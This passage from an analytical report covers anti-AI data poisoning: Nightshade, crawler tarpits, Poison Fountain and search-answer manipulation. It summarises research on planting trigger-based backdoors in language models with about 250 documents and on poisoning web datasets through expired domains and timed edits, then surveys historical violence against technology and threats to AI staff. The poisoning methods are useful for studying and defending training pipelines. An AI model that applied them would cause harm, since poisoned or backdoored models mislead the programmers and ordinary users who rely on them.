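The comparison is weaker for Nightshade, because only the lunch thief eats the hot sauce, while a poisoned model would also harm its users, most of whom took nothing from the artist. So far that harm is hypothetical and, for an image generator, minor. It would be much more serious if someone poisoned medical images that a hospital later used to train a diagnostic program.

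The artists' defence of Nightshade also depends heavily on whether the developer did anything wrong, which courts are still deciding. In August 2024 a US judge allowed artists to go ahead with copyright claims against Stability AI, Midjourney and two other companies, according to Mindgard's *Nightshade Data Poisoning*. Disney and Universal later sued Midjourney too, according to the University of Cambridge. If courts decide that training on published pictures is lawful, artists can no longer say that Nightshade harms only people who break the law, though they could still say that it harms only people who ignored a clear request.

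No court is known to have ruled on whether poisoning one's own work is legal. The US law that prosecutors used against the Anonymous Sudan brothers covers anyone who knowingly transmits information and, by doing so, intentionally damages a computer without authorisation. An AI company could argue that this covers poisoned pictures. The artist could reply that they only put a picture on their own page, and that the company fetched it and chose to use it. The company would also have to prove which pictures caused the damage and admit that it had copied them. Few companies would want to admit this while artists are suing them for copying.

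Artists have the weakest case for poisoning their pictures when they have agreed to the training. Someone who sells a developer a licence to train on their pictures and delivers poisoned ones has deceived a customer, and someone who uploads poisoned pictures to a site whose terms allow training may have broken a contract. A person who generates thousands of poisoned pictures just to ruin a model has no work of their own to protect and is attacking the model.

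## Poisoned text and traps for web crawlers

Website owners who object to AI have text equivalents of the artists' tools. Some set traps that feed crawlers endless meaningless pages, and others serve crawlers text and code with deliberate errors. A little of this material has reached public training data, but it is not known to have damaged any commercial model. Protesters have misled ordinary users more visibly through AI search, which can repeat claims from a new web page without a model being trained on it.

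### From a web page to a language model

A crawler downloads a page, follows its links to other pages and repeats the process, sometimes billions of times. Some developers run their own crawlers, and many also use Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of FineWeb, two open training collections.

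The developer then discards most of what the crawler collected. One program extracts the main text from each page and drops menus and other clutter. Others reject near-copies, pages in unwanted languages, pages that are too short or repetitive, and pages that score badly on an automatic quality test. The developer trains the model on what remains. The last stage is instruction tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on selected examples of good answers so that it works as an assistant.

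A protester can influence what a page contains when a crawler arrives, but has no control over the later steps. Graf and colleagues estimated how much false text would be lost along the way if someone planted it in comments on other people's websites. They simulated the comments to avoid harming real sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of those pages passed all the filters. The chance that an attempt on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training data is therefore

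$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013$$

or about 0.13%. The filters were hardly reacting to the poison, though. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, because the filters reject most pages of any kind, including those that aren't in English. Removing duplicates made no difference. False text in automated advertisements, by contrast, never got through, because it is missing from the copy of the page that Common Crawl saves.

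Earlier research had found more reliable routes. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) described two attacks that guaranteed a place in the data. The first exploits collections that are only lists of web addresses, where anyone who buys an expired address decides what later users download from it. Controlling 0.01% of either of two large image collections this way would cost about $60, according to *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). In the second, an attacker times a false edit to a site such as Wikipedia so that it could enter a saved copy before volunteers reverse it. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a collection of this size. To counter the first attack, they supplied a change to the most popular download program that lets it check whether files have been altered.

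### Traps for crawlers

Website owners can list unwelcome crawlers in a file named robots.txt. In January 2025 a developer who goes by Aaron released Nepenthes, a trap for crawlers that ignore the file. It sends a crawler into a maze of generated pages, each with links to more, and delivers them slowly. The text comes from a Markov chain, a program that picks each word based on which words followed the previous ones in a sample text, so short phrases look normal but the page as a whole is meaningless.

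Iocaine, another trap released that month, generates its pages from strings of words, titles and links, which takes little computation. Zhang and colleagues ran a copy and sent a crawler into it. On a comparable ordinary site, the crawler ran out of pages after 395 requests. In Iocaine, each request produced an average of 4.37 new addresses, and when the researchers stopped at 1,500 requests, 5,053 addresses were still unvisited. Such a crawl ends only when it reaches a limit set by the crawler's operator. Limiting the number of pages per site therefore keeps the waste small, but an operator who sets no limit could lose a great deal of time and bandwidth.

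The makers' aims combine self-defence with revenge. Aaron said "Let's fight back, even if it's not successful", according to Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers*. His description of Nepenthes, quoted by 404 Media, also recommends it to site owners who "just want to see these AI models burn". It is unclear how many site owners have installed it. Ars Technica reported that only a handful had contacted him, and that the project discourages owners from revealing that they use it. Zhang and colleagues counted eight mentions of Nepenthes and three of Iocaine in the Reddit communities they studied, against 465 of Nightshade. People who run web servers may well discuss these programs elsewhere, but nothing suggests mass adoption.

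Cloudflare is the largest company to adopt the idea. Its *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025) announced a free, optional service that leads crawlers to AI-generated pages when they ignore a request to stay away. The pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the site. Cloudflare chose them to avoid spreading misinformation, although Schneier on Security's *AI Data Poisoning* (2025) carried a report that called this benefit unproven. *Scraping the Web?* explains that the links to these pages are invisible to human visitors and carry instructions that keep search engines away.

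AI Labyrinth wastes a crawler's time without trying to damage the model. Cloudflare said AI crawlers were sending its network more than 50 billion requests a day, nearly 1% of its traffic. Zhang and colleagues report that more than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025, but that figure doesn't measure use of the maze.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that became public in January 2026, asks website owners to hide links to a constantly changing supply of corrupted text and code, so that crawlers collect it. In a statement quoted by Futurism, the people behind it agree with the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens humanity, and say "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". A licence fee, which might satisfy an artist who uses Nightshade, would not satisfy them. A person involved told The Register,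 a technology news site, that AI had already spread worldwide and could no longer be stopped, so "What's left is weapons." The same source said the members work for major American AI companies.

In February 2026 the campaign's developer opened a Reddit forum, and by June had announced 11 new versions of the generator. Supporters hoped to serve crawlers a terabyte of poison a day by the end of the year. Someone has also written *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on that inserts hidden links to poisoned pages into forums running Discourse software. Yet the project seems to depend on very few people. Zhang and colleagues found that the developer had written 53.6% of the Reddit forum's posts with a known author, and 22.9% of the comments. Most other participants promoted, discussed or questioned the project.

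The corrupted text looks fairly normal. Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 samples in August 2026 and checked 322 by hand. They found an error in 68% of those they checked, such as an invented fact, a misused programming function or broken logic. One otherwise ordinary sports report named a baseball team that doesn't exist. The rest had no errors, so they would do no harm.

Standard filters do little to stop such errors. When the researchers ran the code samples through a public set of filters for programming data, 93.6% passed, almost as many as ordinary code from GitHub (95.0%). The filters check a document's form, not whether it is true. Only 16.4% of the meaningless text from a crawler trap passed, but a trivial change in formatting raised that to 91.9%. Asking a language model to find the errors in the code wouldn't easily solve the problem, since the six models they tried often disagreed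 with human judges.

But the code result overstates what the campaign can do through websites. Those filters handle files from code repositories, while Poison Fountain serves its material on web pages. Its code would reach the filters only if someone also uploaded it to a repository.

The researchers then looked for the material in collections of web text. Common Crawl held 564 distinct documents from three addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. FineWeb held one page, which a crawler had collected from a Nepenthes maze in early 2025. These are minimum figures, because some owners keep their traps secret and AI companies don't publish what their own crawlers store. Text from the traps can therefore reach these collections, but the amounts found are tiny.

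### What 250 documents can do

People who hope to poison AI can cite research suggesting that a tiny amount of poisoned text is enough. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that about 250 documents could plant a hidden fault in language models of very different sizes. The team came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

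The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for efficient training, so the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens. For the two smaller sizes, they also tried half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents randomly through the data and trained each combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

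Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The researchers wanted to create a backdoor, a fault that stays hidden until a prompt contains the trigger. They measured perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised it by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the score rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

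The number of poisoned documents needed stayed almost the same while the clean text increased more than twentyfold. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needed a fixed percentage of the training data. If that were 0.1%, for instance, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the total. Most people had expected large models to be safer than small ones because the additional clean text would dilute the poison. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the dilution.

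However, the study doesn't show that 250 documents can make a model worse in general. The poisoned models wrote normally unless the trigger phrase appeared. That suits an attacker planting a backdoor, but it is nearly useless to a protester who wants the public to find chatbots unreliable, because users who never typed the phrase would never notice the fault.

General damage is also much harder to cause. An arbitrary trigger phrase appears almost nowhere else, so the poisoned documents contain nearly everything the model learns about it. False statements about French history, however, are diluted by all the accurate text on the subject, as Nightshade's poisoned pictures were by clean ones. If a protester chose a trigger that people normally type, such as a product's name, ordinary pages about the product would teach the model to respond normally, and 250 documents would probably be too few.

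Backdoors may also fade with further training. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as the researchers continued training on clean text. They didn't test whether backdoors survive the full process that turns a raw model into a commercial assistant. When they fine-tuned finished models, including Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than the percentage. But developers usually choose or commission fine-tuning data, so a protester with a website has little chance of getting poisoned text into it.

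### How much of the training data a campaign could reach

Suppose 1,000 websites join a campaign, and a crawler stores 100 poisoned pages from each in an archive of 2 billion pages. The campaign's 100,000 pages then make up 0.005% of the archive. Now suppose the filters pass 5.5% of the poisoned pages and 7.2% of the others, the rates that Graf and colleagues found for planted and original comments. That leaves 5,500 poisoned pages among about 144 million, or 0.0038%. Filtering removes most of the campaign's pages but lowers their share by only about a quarter, because it removes most of the other pages too.

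The table applies the same assumptions to two real cases. One is the material that Zhang and colleagues found in Common Crawl. The other comes from DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), which counted about 40,000 English-language items from Pravda, a network of Russian propaganda sites, in Common Crawl by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier.

| Source of the pages | Pages stored | Share of 2 billion | Pages left after filtering | Share after filtering |
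|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known anti-AI traps and poison | 564 | 0.00003% | 31 | 0.00002% |
| Pravda network, in English | 40,000 | 0.002% | 2,200 | 0.0015% |
| Imagined campaign of 1,000 sites | 100,000 | 0.005% | 5,500 | 0.0038% |

The hypothetical campaign would have far more than 250 documents, so it could perhaps plant a backdoor if every page carried the same trigger. But Poison Fountain spreads its errors over many subjects and programming languages, and only about one in 26,000 pages in the training data would come from the campaign. The web was already full of accidental mistakes, and developers have learned to build useful models from it anyway.

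Pages that all repeat one claim have a better chance of influencing a model. Graf and colleagues trained models of up to 1.3 billion parameters on text that promoted one of two rivals, such as Citroën over Renault. With 0.001% of the tokens poisoned, the largest model preferred the promoted name 63.7% of the time, compared with 52.5% for a clean model. Instruction tuning removed most of this effect, leaving the figures at 53.6% and 51.3%. At a poison rate of 0.1%, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect after tuning, but the two largest kept less than 15%. This suggests that protesters would have more difficulty influencing larger models, although all of these models are tiny by current standards and the trend might not continue.

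Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. In the same study, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish, but about two thirds of the false claims kept their meaning. So text from a Markov chain is unlikely to teach a model anything, while plausible lies can survive several rounds of cleaning. Graf and colleagues recommend that developers filter comments separately from the main text and look for passages added to a page between crawls.

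### False answers from AI search

Protesters can get faster results without affecting a model's training. Many chatbots and search engines look up web pages when a user asks a question, then summarise them. In February 2026 a journalist published a made-up ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs. Within about a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating it, according to a comment in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data*. Training takes far longer than that, so the systems must have found the page by searching.

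In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo showed users a false claim that President Donald Trump had died of rabies caught from his vice president. In *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI*, Dellinger (2026) blamed both poor summarising by the AI and a coordinated effort by members of r/poisonai, a Reddit forum whose members invent stories to mislead AI models. *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (AdNews, 2026) reported that the error appeared to have been fixed by August. The forum had 46,000 followers, and Reddit had taken no action because it considered the posts clearly satire.

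Members of r/poisonai misled the public, at least briefly, which Poison Fountain is not known to have done. But the effect was easy to reverse, since a search company can remove a bad source or correct an answer without retraining a model. The story was also absurd and easy to check, but a plausible false answer about a medicine could do real harm before anyone noticed the error.

### Refusals and bystanders

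The protesters' strongest argument is that crawlers ignored their refusals. Studies cited in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) found that some AI crawlers disregard robots.txt and others obey only parts of it. Crawlers can also slow a site for people. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) describes how the Community Science Institute, which publishes its data for anyone to use, had to block AI crawlers for this reason. An owner in that position has good reason to waste a crawler's time, and a trap on the owner's own server does not harm operators whose crawlers respect the refusal.

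This defence holds only if the trap spares crawlers that obey robots.txt. AI Labyrinth and the Discourse add-on try to do this, but Zhang and colleagues found that the public Nepenthes site left its maze open to every crawler. Poison Fountain's own server returned generated content even when a crawler requested robots.txt, so the crawler could not check whether it was allowed on the site. Anyone who uses Common Crawl, for AI or other research, now has some of these pages in their data.

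Crawling has many uses besides AI. A June 2026 Techdirt article pointed out that journalists, watchdog groups and the Internet Archive, which preserves old versions of websites, depend on it. The writer accepted that AI bots can slow sites or even take them offline. But an archive whose crawler enters a maze fills its limited storage with nonsense, and a search engine may have trouble telling the real site from the generated pages.

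The effects on users are harder to defend. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) notes that poisoned training data would degrade answers, harming users and society as well as the company. Poison Fountain's code errors, for example, would first affect programmers who rely on a chatbot, and then the customers who use their software. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warned in August 2026 of a huge risk of collateral damage. Supporters who believe AI threatens humanity may accept that harm, hoping that people will abandon unreliable models. But people might keep using a faulty model without realising it, and they would then get worse answers while still facing all the risks of depending on AI.

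Small developers could suffer more than the large companies the protesters oppose. Graf and colleagues point out that less text exists in smaller languages, so the same number of false pages makes up a larger share of it. Developers who publish their training data and filters also make it easier for an attacker to prepare text that passes those filters. A community that builds an open model for its own language could therefore be an easier target than OpenAI.

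Poisoned text also makes work for volunteers. Researchers told 404 Media in 2026 that small pieces of text, even in single comments, could fairly consistently make AI systems repeat spam. Reddit's moderators and Wikipedia's editors would have to find and remove such text whether a protester or an advertiser had written it.

Simply blocking crawlers could also make the text available for training less reliable. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 18.0% of reputable news sites appeared to actively block Anthropic's crawler, compared with 10.2% of misinformation sites. But developers can respond to a block by paying for access, and blocking a page doesn't spread false information. A site owner who only wants to protect a server gains little by adding deliberate errors to a block or a trap.

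## Earlier violence against technology and its makers

People were destroying new machines two centuries before anyone poisoned an AI training set, and some have attacked the people who design, sell or own the machines. Most attackers damaged only property, but a few set out to kill. The technology they opposed nearly always went ahead, with the partial exception of some animal research.

### The Luddites

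The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. They destroyed about a thousand stocking-knitting frames in and around Nottinghamshire, and attacked machines that finished woollen cloth in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. The knitters mostly broke the frames of employers who cut wages, hired workers who had not served an apprenticeship, or sold shoddy goods. The Luddites did not object to machinery as such, and knitters had worked on frames for generations.

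Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the government sent some 12,000 soldiers to the affected counties. That April, Luddites shot dead William Horsfall, a Yorkshire mill owner. After trials in York in January 1813, the authorities hanged 17 men, three of them for Horsfall's murder. The mills kept their machines, and machine-breaking died out after a brief return in 1816.

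### CLODO and the computer firms of Toulouse

CLODO was a small French group whose initials stood for a committee to liquidate or subvert computers. Between April 1980 and December 1983 it claimed ten attacks, two of which failed. Most were in or near Toulouse, a centre of the French computer industry.

CLODO's first attack, on the offices of Philips, did nearly two million francs of damage, according to Tréguer (2019), in *Résister aux sociétés de contrôle, subvertir l'informatique dominante*. The group then attacked other computer firms, including the British company ICL. In January 1983 it blew up the regional government's computer centre at night, causing about 30 million francs of damage. The group injured nobody, but according to a local newspaper, the fire it set at the American firm Sperry that October could have caused casualties if it had spread.

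The members described themselves as computer workers who knew the dangers of their trade. They wrote that the powerful used computers to exploit people, keep files on them and repress them. Tréguer points out that the group's name allowed for a better kind of computing in a different society, so the group, like the Luddites, largely opposed the machines' owners. Its targets were also symbols, and Campbell (1988), in *Computer Sites*, used the Philips building as an example of how conspicuous computer sites attract attacks for symbolic reasons.

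Police never identified a member of CLODO, though they thought the people who bombed the government centre knew the building. Nobody outside the group knows why the attacks stopped. CLODO had hoped to cause substantial delays, but French offices kept buying computers.

### Kaczynski's bombs

Ted Kaczynski was an American mathematician who gave up a post at Berkeley and later moved to a cabin in Montana. Between 1978 and 1995 he mailed or planted 16 bombs, which killed three people and injured 23. The dead were computer shop owner Hugh Scrutton, advertising executive Thomas Mosser and timber industry lobbyist Gilbert Murray.

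In 1995 Kaczynski sent newspapers a 35,000-word manifesto, "Industrial Society and Its Future", and threatened to step up the killing unless they printed it. The FBI recommended printing it in the hope that someone would recognise the writer. *The Unabomber's Ethics* (Moen, 2019) recounts that members of his family did. Agents arrested him in April 1996. He pleaded guilty in 1998, received a life sentence and died in prison in 2023.

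Kaczynski's lawyers said he had schizophrenia, while prosecutors argued that his politics were a cover for hatred. Fleming (2024), in *Searching for Ecoterrorism*, tested both accounts against the journals and letters the FBI took from Kaczynski's cabin. He found little evidence of psychosis, and beliefs that had been consistent since before the first bomb. Kaczynski's psychology may help explain why he became violent, but it can't explain why he chose scientists and executives over people he had personal grudges against. Both explanations can be partly right, which may also be true in the Altman case, where the lawyers disagree along similar lines.

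### The argument of the manifesto

Kaczynski began with the claim that people need goals that take real effort, and need to reach a reasonable share of them. Hunter-gatherers met this need by finding food and shelter. Industry has made survival easy for most people in rich countries, so they turn to substitutes such as sport, research or activism, which in his view never fully satisfy them. Large organisations also need orderly behaviour, so society trains people to suppress natural impulses. He blamed these conditions for much modern depression and anxiety.

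Kaczynski next claimed that society cannot keep the good parts of technology and discard the rest, because modern technologies depend on one another. A new device usually looks like a benefit, and people can ignore it at first, but society rearranges itself around the device until they can't. His example was the car, which gave people freedom to travel, but cities then spread out so far that many had to drive. He thought reform would always fail, because each technical advance is attractive on its own and the loss of freedom is gradual. He also expected people to hand more and more decisions to intelligent machines, until they depended on the machines too much to switch them off.

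He concluded that only the collapse of the industrial system could restore freedom. He accepted that many people would die in a collapse, but thought a later one would be worse because the system would have grown.

Fleming traces Kaczynski's critique of technology mainly to the French sociologist Jacques Ellul, and his psychology to popular science by the zoologist Desmond Morris and the psychologist Martin Seligman. The worry that people can lose the ability to refuse a technology is reasonable, and many peaceful writers share it. The claim that reform always fails is much weaker, since governments have phased out leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Kaczynski could have replied that those bans left the system as a whole unchanged, but they show that a society can give up a technology without collapsing.

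### Why the killing does not follow

Kaczynski's argument, even if accepted in full, gives no good reason to kill the owner of a computer shop. He believed that no individual steers the technological system. If he was right, killing a scientist or an executive achieves almost nothing, because someone else will take the job. He seems to have known this early on. In a 1971 journal entry quoted by Fleming, he wrote that his motive was revenge and that he did not expect to accomplish anything by it.

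In the manifesto, Kaczynski gave another reason for the bombings, that he had to kill people to get the public's attention. The bombs did get his text printed. But his plan for a revolution depended on a small core of committed people, and the bombs put off some of the most likely recruits. John Zerzan, an anarchist writer who became one of his closest defenders, objected that a parcel bomb could easily kill a child or a mail carrier. Murray died opening one that Kaczynski had addressed to his predecessor. Ellul had found many readers, including Kaczynski, without hurting anyone.

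The killings also conflict with the freedom Kaczynski claimed to defend. He defined it as control over the life-and-death matters of one's own existence, and his bombs took that control away from the people who opened them. He never gave a believable account of how the deaths would lead to a revolution. Without one, a sympathiser cannot justify them by saying that revolutions always sacrifice some people's freedom for that of others. An essay on the history website Bunk praises some of his criticisms of technology but likewise concludes that his methods had no chance of solving the problems.

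### Who reads Kaczynski now

The manifesto has appeared in more than a dozen languages. Its readers agree on little besides technology, and Fleming finds them among both anarchists and neo-fascists. Far-right attackers have drawn on it. Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, plagiarised it. The man who attacked a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in 2022 quoted the manifesto's passages against the left, according to the University of Oslo's *Ted Kaczynski, Anti-Technology Radicalism and Eco-Fascism*. Neither man attacked a technological target. Kaczynski condemned ecofascism in a 2020 essay and wrote that opponents of technology should promote racial mixing. The New Statesman (2023) described his admirers on the American online right and judged them nothing to worry about for the time being.

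Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, is more concerned. In *Back to Basics*, Lubrano (2025) described the return of the anarchist magazine *325*, whose new issue presents advanced technology as a single "mega-machine" that enslaves people. The National (2025) reported his view that job losses and AI's burden on power grids could make people on both the far left and far right easier to recruit.

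Lubrano (2026) reports in *A Silent Escalation* that Italian police recently detained a man in Rome for allegedly planning attacks inspired by Kaczynski. The man allegedly ran an Instagram page with more than 200,000 followers. The follower count is poor evidence of support for violence, since people follow such pages out of curiosity or for the jokes. Lubrano warns against treating lawful critics of technology as extremists, partly because this could strengthen the extremists' case.

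### Bombs against nanotechnology

Kaczynski's best-known imitator is a Mexican group called Individualists Tending to the Wild (ITS, from its Spanish initials). In April 2011 it sent a bomb to the head of engineering and nanotechnology at a university in Tultitlán, near Mexico City. The bomb wounded a security guard, and experts disposed of a second one in May.

On August 8 a parcel reached Armando Herrera Corral, who ran the technology-transfer centre at the Monterrey Institute of Technology. He asked a colleague, the robotics researcher Alejandro Aceves López, to open it. The explosion pierced Aceves's lung and left a piece of metal near his heart, while Herrera suffered burns and a burst eardrum. *Armed resistance* (Phillips, 2012) reports that, according to police, only part of the explosive went off and a full detonation could have destroyed the building. In December another parcel burned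 a teacher's hand in Pachuca.

ITS opposed human progress and wrote that nanotechnology was the furthest advance of that progress and would contaminate the environment. Gizmodo's *Terrorists attack nanotechnology labs with bombs* reports that the group also feared "gray goo", tiny machines that copy themselves until they destroy the world. Nobody has built such machines. The group also sent an incendiary device to Greenpeace's Mexican office because it considered Greenpeace too soft.

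Universities responded with sniffer dogs, bag searches and evacuation drills. At one campus in Puebla, visitors had to pass a 15-minute identity check, and two guards escorted them to their meetings. But the number of students on Mexican nanotechnology programmes rose from 500 in 2011 to 800 in 2012, and every researcher Phillips interviewed said the attacks would not discourage them from their work. Silvia Ribeiro of the ETC Group, a lawful organisation that wanted a moratorium on nanotechnology research, thought the bombings had helped the industry by forcing the public to side with either nanotechnology or the bombers.

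ITS later claimed many attacks that it probably didn't commit. In 2016 it claimed the murder of a university employee in Mexico City, which investigators traced to a quarrel with a co-worker. The next year it claimed the killing of a student, but the evidence pointed to her boyfriend. It also announced branches in other countries, with little confirmation. The campaign had no clear end, and no one is known to have been convicted of the 2011 bombings.

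### The Zurich plot and the Genoa shooting

European anarchists had already tried to attack a nanotechnology centre. On April 15, 2010, Swiss police stopped a car near the Albis Pass and found explosives, according to the Office of the Attorney General of Switzerland's *Foiled attack on IBM comes to court* (2011). The three people inside also had leaflets claiming an attack on the centre, which IBM was building near Zurich. A court found them guilty of conspiring to destroy the centre and gave them sentences ranging from just over three years to three years and eight months, as Swissinfo's *Eco-terrorists jailed for foiled IBM attack* reported.

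The plot hurt nobody, but later attacks by its supporters did. In late 2010 a letter bomb seriously injured the hand of an employee at the Swiss embassy in Rome, and another bomb hurt a man at the Chilean embassy the same day. Swissinfo reported that the Informal Anarchist Federation, a loose Italian network, mentioned the three prisoners when it claimed responsibility. The IBM centre opened in May 2011.

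On May 7, 2012, two men on a motorbike shot Roberto Adinolfi, head of the nuclear engineering company Ansaldo Nucleare, in the leg outside his home in Genoa. A cell of the same network claimed the shooting and cited his career in nuclear energy, according to the Associated Press' *Anti-nuke anarchists claim Italy shooting of nuke expert* (2014). Reuters' *Italian anarchists jailed for shooting businessman* (2013) named the Italian Anarchist Federation instead, but that is a separate and much older organisation with the same initials.

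Italy's highest court upheld the convictions of Alfredo Cospito and Nicola Gai but reduced their sentences to about nine and a half years and just under nine years, according to Blitz Quotidiano's *Attentato Adinolfi, Cassazione conferma condanne ad Alfredo Cospito e Nicola Gai*. Cospito later received 23 years for bombing a police academy, according to ANSA's *Cospito gets 23 years for Carabinieri academy bombing* (2023). The shooting had no evident effect on Italian nuclear power. Voters had rejected new plants in a referendum eleven months before the attack.

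### Phone masts and 5G

In the spring of 2020, false claims spread online that 5G mobile networks caused Covid-19 or made it worse. Within about six weeks, people in Britain had attacked more than 70 phone masts, mostly with fire, and others attacked masts in the Netherlands. Some also threatened telecoms engineers in the street.

The attackers opposed 5G, but many of the masts they set on fire carried no 5G equipment. One mast served a temporary hospital for Covid patients in Birmingham. The fires caused no known deaths. A court in Liverpool jailed one man for three years. The attacks declined later that year, and operators repaired the masts and continued to build 5G networks.

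### Sabotage by environmental and animal-rights activists

Environmental and animal-rights activists have broken the law far more often than people who oppose technology in general, but have rarely killed. Fleming cites a count of 11,562 illegal incidents connected with the two movements between 1973 and 2010, of which four were fatal. Kaczynski committed three of the four, though Fleming argues that he wasn't an environmentalist. The fourth was the 2002 murder of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn by an animal-rights activist, who said he had acted to protect Muslims.

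The Earth Liberation Front (ELF), which burned a ski resort, car dealerships and laboratories, called itself non-violent on the grounds that its actions had physically harmed no one. This was partly luck, since an arsonist can't be sure that a building is empty or that firefighters will be safe. But the restraint also came from belief, as radical environmentalists tend to regard all life as sacred. Kaczynski, by contrast, saw nature as a violent struggle and killing as part of it. Another study that Fleming cites found that animal-rights extremists were more than five times as likely as environmental extremists to target people.

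The ELF did little to stop the research it opposed. In 2001 its members burned down a horticulture centre at the University of Washington because they believed a scientist there was genetically engineering poplar trees. He said his trees were ordinary hybrids. The fire also destroyed other people's work, including conservation research. The university rebuilt the centre.

Campaigns against animal research achieved more, particularly in Britain. In January 2004 the University of Cambridge dropped its plan for a primate laboratory because of rising costs, including security. That July, a contractor working on Oxford's new animal laboratory quit under pressure from activists, and construction stopped for more than a year. Oxford found other builders, kept their names secret and opened the laboratory in 2008. A farming family in Staffordshire stopped breeding guinea pigs for research after years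 of intimidation, during which activists stole a relative's body from her grave. In California, a neuroscientist stopped his research on monkeys in 2006 after activists harassed him and his family.

Activists who wanted to close Huntingdon Life Sciences, a testing company, pressured its banks, insurers and suppliers. The company moved its stock market listing to the United States but kept its British laboratories. Courts later jailed the campaign's leaders, one of them for 11 years.

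Some research therefore stopped or moved, and much of the rest became more guarded. But the number of procedures on animals in Britain still rose from about 2.7 million in 2000 to 4.1 million in 2013, mainly because scientists were breeding more genetically modified mice. It is also hard to say how much the crimes achieved, because many more people were protesting lawfully against the same laboratories.

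### What the cases have in common

| Case | Attackers | Killed or injured | Outcome for attackers | Effect on the technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Local bands | Mill owner killed | Executions | Mills kept their machines |
| CLODO | Small group | None | Never identified | None evident |
| Kaczynski | One man | 3 killed, 23 injured | Life in prison | None evident |
| ITS, 2011 attacks | Group of unknown size | At least 4 injured | No known conviction | More security; enrolment rose |
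| IBM plot | Cell of three | None in the plot | Prison | Centre opened |
| Genoa shooting | Two men | 1 injured | Prison | None evident |
| 5G arson | Unconnected individuals | No known deaths | Some jailed | Network expanded |
| British animal-rights campaigns | Cells and networks | Some injured | Leaders jailed | Some projects stopped; total grew |

Kaczynski worked alone, and of the modern attackers he killed the most people and kept attacking the longest before he was caught. A lone attacker has no accomplice who can inform on him and nobody to talk him out of attacking. The ELF's main American cell collapsed after a member secretly recorded the others for the FBI. But CLODO and ITS were also groups, and CLODO's members were never caught, while ITS used bombs against people. An attacker's beliefs about killing seem to matter at least as much as whether he works alone.

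Attackers mostly chose targets they could easily reach, such as a shop, a university office or a roadside mast. Fleming notes that Kaczynski apparently picked some of his targets from a radical environmentalist magazine. As a result, many victims had little to do with the grievance, like the security guard in Tultitlán and the embassy employee in Rome. Better security at the obvious target may also send attackers elsewhere. Activists who couldn't get into a British laboratory went to its suppliers or the homes of its staff.

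None of these campaigns stopped a technology altogether. The animal-rights activists came closest, probably because laboratories relied on contractors and breeders who could drop the work without losing much. Suppliers to AI companies earn much more from that business, so the same pressure would likely affect them less.

These figures don't establish how often opponents of technology turn violent. Attackers killed or injured someone in five of the eight cases in the table, or six counting the embassy bombs, but people remember these cases partly because of the victims. In the count that Fleming cites, only about one incident in 2,900 was fatal. That count covers movements that mostly don't oppose technology, and Kaczynski carried out three quarters of its fatal attacks, which would be excluded if he belongs in another category.

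Lubrano notes that nobody has built a global database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often misclassify them. False claims like those of ITS would inflate any count, and minor sabotage that nobody claims or reports would be missing from it. Estimating how likely a believer is to become violent would require knowing how many people share the beliefs but never attack anyone, which nobody has measured.

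## Attacks on AI executives and laboratories

Attacks on the AI industry's people and offices are recent and still rare. The most serious was the firebombing of Sam Altman's home on April 10, 2026. The attacker allegedly meant to kill Altman and then tried to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The other incidents that became widely known between November 2025 and September 2026 were an alleged threat to OpenAI's staff, a shooting near Altman's home and an attack on a research institute in Montreal. No AI worker was reported injured in any of these incidents.

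### The threat to OpenAI's staff

On November 21, 2025, OpenAI told employees to stay inside its San Francisco offices. Its security team wrote in an internal message that a man from Stop AI, a small protest group that wants to end the development of advanced AI, had expressed interest in physically harming employees and had visited the company's premises before. That morning police had received a call about a man allegedly making threats near the offices. The company advised employees to remove their badges when leaving and not to wear clothes with its logo.

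Stop AI itself raised much of the alarm. It said that the man, one of its founders, had assaulted a member who refused to give him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced non-violence. Members feared he might get a weapon, so they contacted the police and warned AI companies. A few hours before the lockdown, the man posted that he was no longer part of the group.

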